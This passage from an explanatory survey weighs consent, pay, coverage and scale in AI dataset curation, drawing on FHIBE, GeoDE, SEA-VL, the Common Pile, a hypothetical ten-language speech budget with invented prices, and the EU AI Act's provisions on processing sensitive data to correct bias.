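A curator could add missing pictures of Laotian festivals without recruiting anyone if an image generator could produce convincing ones. Cahyawijaya and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro by asking for pictures of people eating particular dishes, visiting World Heritage sites or taking part in traditions. Reviewers rated samples for correctness from 1 (irrelevant to the request) to 3 (correct).

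The best-scoring image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored only 1.42 for food and 1.38 for traditions, while real photographs scored close to 3. If every picture had been either completely right or irrelevant, a score of 1.42 would mean that about one in five was right. Most of the generated pictures also looked unnatural. The researchers left the generated pictures out of the dataset, partly because the generators had restrictive licences.

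The likely reason is that generators are trained on existing pictures, mostly from the web, which include few examples of some dishes and ceremonies. When real pictures of a subject are scarce, a curator has more need of synthetic ones, but the generator has also had fewer examples to learn from. One of the curators interviewed had made a similar objection to synthetic data.

The test was limited because one person rated each subject, and the requests were short and in English. A longer description of a dish might have produced a better picture, but someone would have to know the dish well to write it and check the result.

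Two later studies give mixed evidence about newer generators. In *Culture in Action* (2025), every generator tested made more faithful pictures of social activities in the Global North than in the Global South. On a measure of faithfulness, Qwen-Image, one of the newer ones, scored 0.60 for the North and 0.55 for the South. The generators were best at activities found everywhere, such as eating or attending concerts, and worst at culturally specific ones, such as celebrations.

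*Where Culture Fades* (2025) suggests that image generators have some cultural knowledge they don't use. The researchers tested 15 language and culture combinations with prompts that only named an object. By adjusting particular units inside the models, they made the pictures more culturally appropriate without reducing general quality. This could help where a generator was trained on enough examples of a culture, but it cannot supply details that were never in the training data.

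Both studies date from November 2025 and use different measures from SEA-VL's, so they do not show how far its result has changed. It is still unclear whether the generators of 2026 could pass SEA-VL's test. A curator could find out cheaply by asking local reviewers to rate 50 pictures of each subject, as Cahyawijaya and colleagues did.

Even an accurate image generator would not solve the consent problem, because its training pictures may come from people who never gave permission. Text has a similar problem.

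### Openly licensed text in the Common Pile

Curators of text can avoid asking each writer for permission by using only material that anyone may reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected about 8 terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, computer code and books whose copyright had expired. They accepted only licences that allow any use, which ruled out those that forbid commercial use or changes. They also avoided text written by language models trained on unlicensed material, because the legal status of such text is unsettled.

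Much of the work was checking licences, because websites often republish other people's work under a licence they have no right to grant. The researchers checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own material. They transcribed over 470,000 hours of video from these channels. The paper's main text gives no cost for any of this.

"The Common Pile v0.1" trained two language models with 7 billion parameters, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. Comma v0.1-1T beat older models of the same size, trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, on more than half of the tests, and did especially well on code and academic knowledge. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat both Comma models on most tests.

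In a smaller but more direct comparison, the researchers trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests. A filtered version of the Common Pile was best on two tests of academic and scientific knowledge, but clearly worse on several tests of common sense, including HellaSwag, in which a model predicts what is likely to happen next in an everyday situation.

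Kandpal and colleagues note that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented in their dataset. This is consistent with who uses open licences, since researchers, officials and programmers often do, while people writing about their hobbies seldom do. Patents are the dataset's second-largest source, and much of its informal writing is technical discussion on Stack Exchange, GitHub and chat channels about the Ubuntu operating system. Kandpal and colleagues did not measure coverage of dialects.

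The dataset is also mainly in English, and the researchers chose to filter out other languages before training. Using open licences did not require this. Common Corpus, another open collection of about the same size, covers more languages and has much less English. A curator could combine the two, but would have to recheck many licences because some Common Corpus documents lack full licence records.

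Scale was a tighter limit, and the researchers planned to use some sources up to six times to reach 1 trillion tokens. For the longer run they repeated the same mixture, so the model was trained on some sources up to 16 times. They think a mixture designed for 2 trillion tokens would have done better, so the result probably understates what open text can achieve.

An open licence is weaker evidence of consent than FHIBE's signed form. Someone who released an essay for any use years ago may not have expected it to train a language model. As with photographs, the licence comes from the copyright owner, not the people the text describes. The Common Pile contains 6.7 million court cases, whose parties did not choose to be in a dataset. Before training, the researchers removed email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, but this would leave most names in place.

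Nobody received payment for the text. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a typical training set would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. A curator who uses openly licensed text avoids both that cost and the legal risk of taking text without permission, but can collect only the kinds of writing that people already give away.

### The four datasets compared

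The last column of the table shows which entries a reader can reasonably compare.

| | FHIBE | GeoDE | SEA-VL | Common Pile | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,318 images | 61,940 images | 8,018 crowdsourced and about 1.27 million crawled images | 8 terabytes of text | Images only |
| Coverage | 81 countries and areas, very uneven | Six regions and 40 objects, fairly even | 11 countries, very uneven | 30 sources, mainly English | No, the categories differ |
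| Consent or licence | Signed consent with a right to withdraw | Photographers' permission | Contributors' permission, but none for crawled images | Open licence or public domain | Partly |
| Pay | Median of 12 times the minimum wage | Paid, rate not given | Credit towards authorship | None | No |
| Reported cost | $758,500 | About $67,000 | 85 days of crowdsourcing, 4 days of filtering | Not given | FHIBE and GeoDE, with care |
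| Cost per released image | $74, or $30 for collection alone | $1.08 | Not given | Not applicable | FHIBE and GeoDE, with care |
| Main cost left out | Staff time | Researchers' time | Volunteers' time and the original crawl | Staff time | No |

FHIBE cost about 28 times as much to collect per released image as GeoDE. Consent alone does not explain the difference, because GeoDE's contributors also consented and were paid. They photographed objects and avoided people, so the curators did not need consent forms from anyone in the pictures. FHIBE also required far more labelling. Annotators marked up to 33 points on each body and divided it into up to 28 kinds of region, such as an arm or a piece of jewellery.

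The two datasets also have different uses. FHIBE's terms forbid training models on it, except to detect or reduce bias, so its cost is that of a test set. With $100,000, a curator could buy about 93,000 photographs of objects at GeoDE's rate, or about 3,300 usable pictures of people at FHIBE's collection rate. The FHIBE figure assumes that someone else has already paid for the lawyers, the checks and the platform.

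## Arguments about which goal should give way

A curator who knows what consent and coverage cost still has to decide which to give up when money runs out. There are at least five answers, and some are compatible.

### Collecting only what curators can document

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of ever larger language models, argue that scale should give way to documentation. They warn of "documentation debt", which builds up when curators leave a dataset undocumented until it is too large to describe. They recommend budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as that budget can cover. Their premise is that nobody can correct, or answer for, faults in undocumented data.

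*Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2019) describes what closer supervision could involve. At the Hoover archives in California, a committee writes a mission statement and bases a policy on it for what to collect and where to look. Professional curators then judge whether each possible acquisition is rare, authentic and useful to future readers. Finally, they go through individual documents and may discard some for privacy reasons. Archivists also record how they made these decisions.

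Jo and Gebru apply the method to WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI collected from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes and used to train its language model GPT-2. They draft a mission statement for a companion dataset of everyday American English from people who rarely write online. Researchers could collect it by using community archives, recording oral histories, or sending staff to rural areas.

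A limit on size could harm the people it is supposed to help. If speakers of a rare language write one web page in 100,000, a dataset small enough to document will contain very few of their pages. Jo and Gebru answer that archives actively look for material from missing groups. They concede that this takes time and money, and that selective collecting gives archivists power over whose material is included. But they argue that this power is less concentrated under several layers of review than when one engineer compiles a dataset alone.

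How strict the limit is depends on what counts as documentation. A random sample of 10,000 captions can estimate a 0.3% rate of hateful captions to within about 0.1 points, whether the dataset holds a million captions or a billion. A sample of the same size from LAION-5B would have had less than a 1 in 500 chance of including any of the confirmed abuse images. Sampling can describe a dataset's common features with little work at any size, but finding rare, serious faults requires searching the whole dataset. The case for a limit is therefore strongest when a single bad example can do great harm.

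### Collecting as much as possible

The opposite view is that fairness requires scale, because rare groups appear in useful numbers only in very large collections. This argument depends on the assumptions that these groups are online, that a model benefits from the number of their examples even if their share of the data stays small, and that commissioning the same number of examples would cost too much. The gains for Telugu from a larger web collection support all three assumptions.

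Bender and colleagues reply that size does not guarantee diversity, because some people are excluded at every stage before a dataset exists. Some have no internet access, and harassment drives others off the large platforms. Surveys cited in their paper found that 67% of Reddit users in the United States were men and that at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Some older people write about age discrimination on their own blogs, but few sites link to those blogs, so crawlers are less likely to find them.

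A larger crawl cannot help a group whose pages the crawler never reaches. Supporters of scale can reply that crawling is still the cheapest source of data for groups that are rare but online, and that data in related languages can partly fill other gaps. This argument is good for Telugu but weak for Māori, for which accuracy remained very low even with 100 billion examples.

Another argument concerns who benefits from larger models. Bender and colleagues ask whether people in the Maldives, who are threatened by rising seas, should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody is building similar models for their language, Dhivehi. Improving average performance would not address this unequal distribution of benefits and harms.

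### Fair tests and imperfect training data

One compromise is to spend the fairness budget on evaluation data and accept large, flawed datasets for training. Evaluation sets can be small, so even a modest budget can pay for consent, balance and careful labels.

Good tests of fairness are scarce. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 28 computer vision datasets that researchers used to study fairness between 2014 and 2021. Curators had designed only eight of them with fairness in mind. Other datasets often lack information about the people pictured, so researchers have to guess race, gender or age from appearance. Andrews and colleagues therefore address their recommendations to people who build evaluation datasets.

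Even after a bias is measured, someone has to pay for the missing data needed to remove it. A company may see no commercial reason to do so, like the clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers.

A good audit result can also be misleading. Bender and colleagues point out that auditors have to decide in advance which groups to compare, and usually start with categories that matter in the United States, such as race and gender. A test built on those categories could miss discrimination by caste. Automated scoring adds further errors, since some tools rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalised group.

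Supporters can reply that without a test, nobody would know which data to collect. This is a good reason to test first, but not to stop after testing. A curator could set aside part of the budget to correct whatever the test finds. Those corrections would still leave one unfairness, which is that the people in the scraped training data never agreed to be included.

### Separate datasets for separate places

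Curators could build a separate dataset for each place or use instead of one for everyone. Supporters of this approach assume that no single mix of examples suits every country, and that local people know best which categories and labels fit. A narrow purpose also makes it easier to tell contributors what they are agreeing to.

Jo and Gebru discuss a model from archives, Mukurtu, which lets Indigenous communities store their own material, describe it in their own terms, flag what is sensitive and decide who may see it. Bender and colleagues praise a machine learning project, Masakhane, which develops translation for African languages with the participation of their speakers and without amassing terabytes of text.

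The main difficulty is cost, because each project has to pay for its own legal advice, checks and software. The FHIBE project spent about $450,000 on these. Ten projects with the same expenses would spend $4.5 million before buying any pictures. The places that general datasets serve worst are often the least able to pay.

Jo and Gebru suggest consortia, in which institutions share costs and holdings. Libraries had formed more than 170 such consortia by 2003, partly to buy expensive journals together and avoid duplicating one another's collections. Andrews and colleagues also recommend consortia, and suggest that conferences accept dataset proposals before collection begins, so that researchers don't have to spend the money before knowing they can publish.

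Consortia have brought bureaucracy and delay, and richer members can gain more influence. Companies may also refuse to share valuable data. Even a well-run consortium only reduces the cost, and someone still has to pay the rest. Two US public bodies funded Mukurtu, and public or charitable funding seems most realistic for languages whose speakers are not profitable customers.

### Consent and minimum pay as fixed limits

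The last position is that a curator should never trade away consent or minimum pay. The curator first rules out every option that violates either requirement, then looks for the trade-off frontier among the rest. A dataset scraped without permission is excluded, however large or cheap it is. This position assumes that benefits to a model's users cannot justify using someone's face or voice without asking.

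Andrews and colleagues come close to this position, but they offer recommendations, not an absolute rule. They want explicit consent from everyone identifiable in an image. People must have enough information, understand it and be free to refuse, and they must have a simple way to withdraw later. If someone is too young or too impaired to consent, the curator needs a guardian's permission and should also seek the person's own agreement. The person's refusal overrides the guardian's permission. Contributors should earn more than the local minimum wage, and more still for complex tasks.

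A fixed limit could leave some groups worse off, because if nobody can afford to ask them, they may get no dataset at all and a product that works badly for them. At GeoDE's price, a billion images would cost more than $1 billion. Andrews and colleagues accept that their recommendations may not extend to datasets of that size, but respond that organisations already spend heavily on training models and could redirect some of that money to the people who supply the data. That is a fair reply to a large company, but it does little to help a small university group.

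A curator who obtains signed consent and pays a legal wage could still exploit people who have few alternatives. Andrews and colleagues mention an attempt to reduce racial bias by recruiting homeless people of colour, who may have found the money hard to refuse.

### One budget for ten languages

Suppose a curator has $200,000 to build a speech dataset in ten languages. Eight have plenty of recordings online. The other two have few speakers online and only 20 hours of recordings each. The prices here are invented:

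- A scraped hour with a machine transcript costs $10.
- Paying a speaker to listen to a scraped hour and document it costs another $30.
- A commissioned hour, including consent, fair pay and documentation, costs $100 in the eight larger languages and $200 in the two smaller ones.
- Running a language as a separate project adds $10,000.

| Approach | Hours in each larger language | Hours in each smaller language | Total hours | Hours with consent |
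|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document everything | 395 | 200 | 3,560 | 360 |
| Largest scale | 2,495 | 20 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Fair test, scraped training data | 2,215 | 40 | 17,800 | 200 |
| Ten separate projects | 100 | 50 | 900 | 900 |
| Consent and pay as limits | 167 | 167 | about 1,670 | all |

The first row assumes that the curator follows Jo and Gebru's advice and commits in a mission statement to 200 hours in each smaller language. A curator who documented the dataset without that commitment would have 620 hours in each larger language but still only 20 in each smaller one. The third row includes 20 commissioned hours of test recordings per language, which cost $24,000 in total. The test would probably show that the model works badly in the two smaller languages, but the curator would have no money left to improve it.

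The largest dataset has the least speech in the two smaller languages. Even if commissioning an hour in those languages cost $4,000 instead of $200, splitting the money to give every language equal hours would still buy slightly more than the 20 hours available online. For these languages there is little conflict between consent and scale, because the curator has to approach speakers anyway.

The conflict is in the other eight. A curator could commission 167 hours in each smaller language and spend the rest of the budget scraping 1,665 hours in each larger one. Compared with that mixture, requiring consent everywhere would reduce recordings in the larger languages by nine-tenths without benefiting the smaller ones.

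Ten separate projects do poorly here because half the budget goes on overheads. If a consortium reduced overheads to $3,000 per language, the projects could collect 170 hours in each larger language and 85 in each smaller one. The projects might also produce more useful recordings, but a count of hours doesn't measure usefulness. It also doesn't measure how much a model learns about one language from recordings in another, so scraping may help the smaller languages more than the table suggests if they have close relatives among the larger ones.

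### Privacy and the measurement of bias

To compare a model's errors between groups, a tester has to know who belongs to each group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020) is about obtaining this kind of demographic data. Suppose the speech dataset includes 50 speakers of one of the smaller languages, and the curator records their village, age band and gender. With five villages, five age bands and two genders, there are 50 combinations, or an average of one speaker in each. Neighbours could therefore identify a speaker from the same details a tester would use to check for unequal performance.

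Xiang (2022), who led the FHIBE project, examines this conflict in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*. Being seen exposes people to surveillance, but avoiding it does not protect them from being mis-seen, which exposes them to a system's mistakes. In a summary for Sony AI, Xiang notes that facial recognition has been less reliable for people of colour but has still been used to watch their communities. A ban could resolve that case, but it would be a poor solution for self-driving cars, which need to detect every pedestrian, including those who never agreed to appear in a dataset.

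Xiang discusses several ways to balance the two risks, including exceptions in privacy law, data collection by trusted third parties and a legal right against being mis-seen. Andrews and colleagues also point to practical obstacles, such as mistrust of clinical research among African Americans and the stigma that some women face if they are photographed. They recommend asking people to describe themselves, explaining how curators will use the answers, and publishing only totals for attributes such as disability.

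### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, generally forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) points out that the GDPR had no specific EU-level exemption for processing such data to detect bias.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as recruitment software, to process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) presents this as a right that accompanies the Act's burdens on providers, but notes that providers of other systems could not use it. The data also could not be used for other purposes. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a company that collects sensitive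 data to correct a recruitment tool and then uses it for something else, which would break both the AI Act and the GDPR.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. In their response, *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EU's data protection authorities accepted that processing sensitive data puts the people concerned at risk, but noted that uncorrected bias may pose a wider risk to everyone whose data the system later processes. They supported the broader scope in principle, but wanted to limit it to serious cases and keep the stricter test of necessity.

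The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), largely followed that advice. It deleted Article 10(5) and inserted the current Article 4a.

| Text | Who may process sensitive data to correct bias | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(5), 2024 | Providers of high-risk systems | Strictly necessary |
| Proposed Article 4a, November 2025 | Providers of high-risk systems | Necessary |
| Proposed Article 4a, November 2025 | Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other systems and models | Necessary and proportionate |
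| Article 4a, July 2026 | All of the above | Strictly necessary |

Deployers are organisations that use an AI system, such as an employer using recruitment software. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the bias must also be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The regulation gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits.

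Everyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures restrict reuse and protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
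- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a's bans on sharing and keeping the data conflict with fairness of release. A company could use the article to test its speech recogniser privately, but not to publish a benchmark that labels speakers by ethnic origin. FHIBE could publish its participants' ancestry because it relied on their consent. Article 4a also appears not to cover a university group that only publishes datasets, since it applies to providers and deployers of AI. For the same reason, it fits poorly with Xiang's idea of trusted third parties.

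Providers can already use Article 4a, although the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For other systems, Article 4a permits these checks but does not require them, so a company has no duty under this article to find out how its speech recogniser performs for an ethnic minority.

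### Disagreements about facts and values

Some of these disagreements would end if both sides had the same information, which suggests they are about facts rather than values. For example, a supporter of scale who learned that only 20 hours of a language existed online would have to drop the claim that more scraping would help its speakers. Whether companies correct the biases that tests reveal is also a factual question, and researchers could answer it by retesting the same products a year later.

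The dispute over consent in the eight larger languages, by contrast, could continue even if both sides agreed that asking everyone would reduce each language from 1,665 hours to 167, and agreed on how much accuracy would be lost. One side might still think the loss too great, while the other might think that no gain in accuracy entitles a curator to use people's voices without their consent. Similarly, accountants can work out what ten local datasets would cost, but not whether companies, taxpayers or the speakers ought to pay.

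Other disputes combine facts and values. Under Article 4a, a company has to show that anonymised data would not be effective. An experiment could establish that a test on anonymised data detects a five-point gap between groups but misses a two-point gap. Whether that test is good enough depends on how much harm a two-point gap does and how much privacy people should give up to find it.
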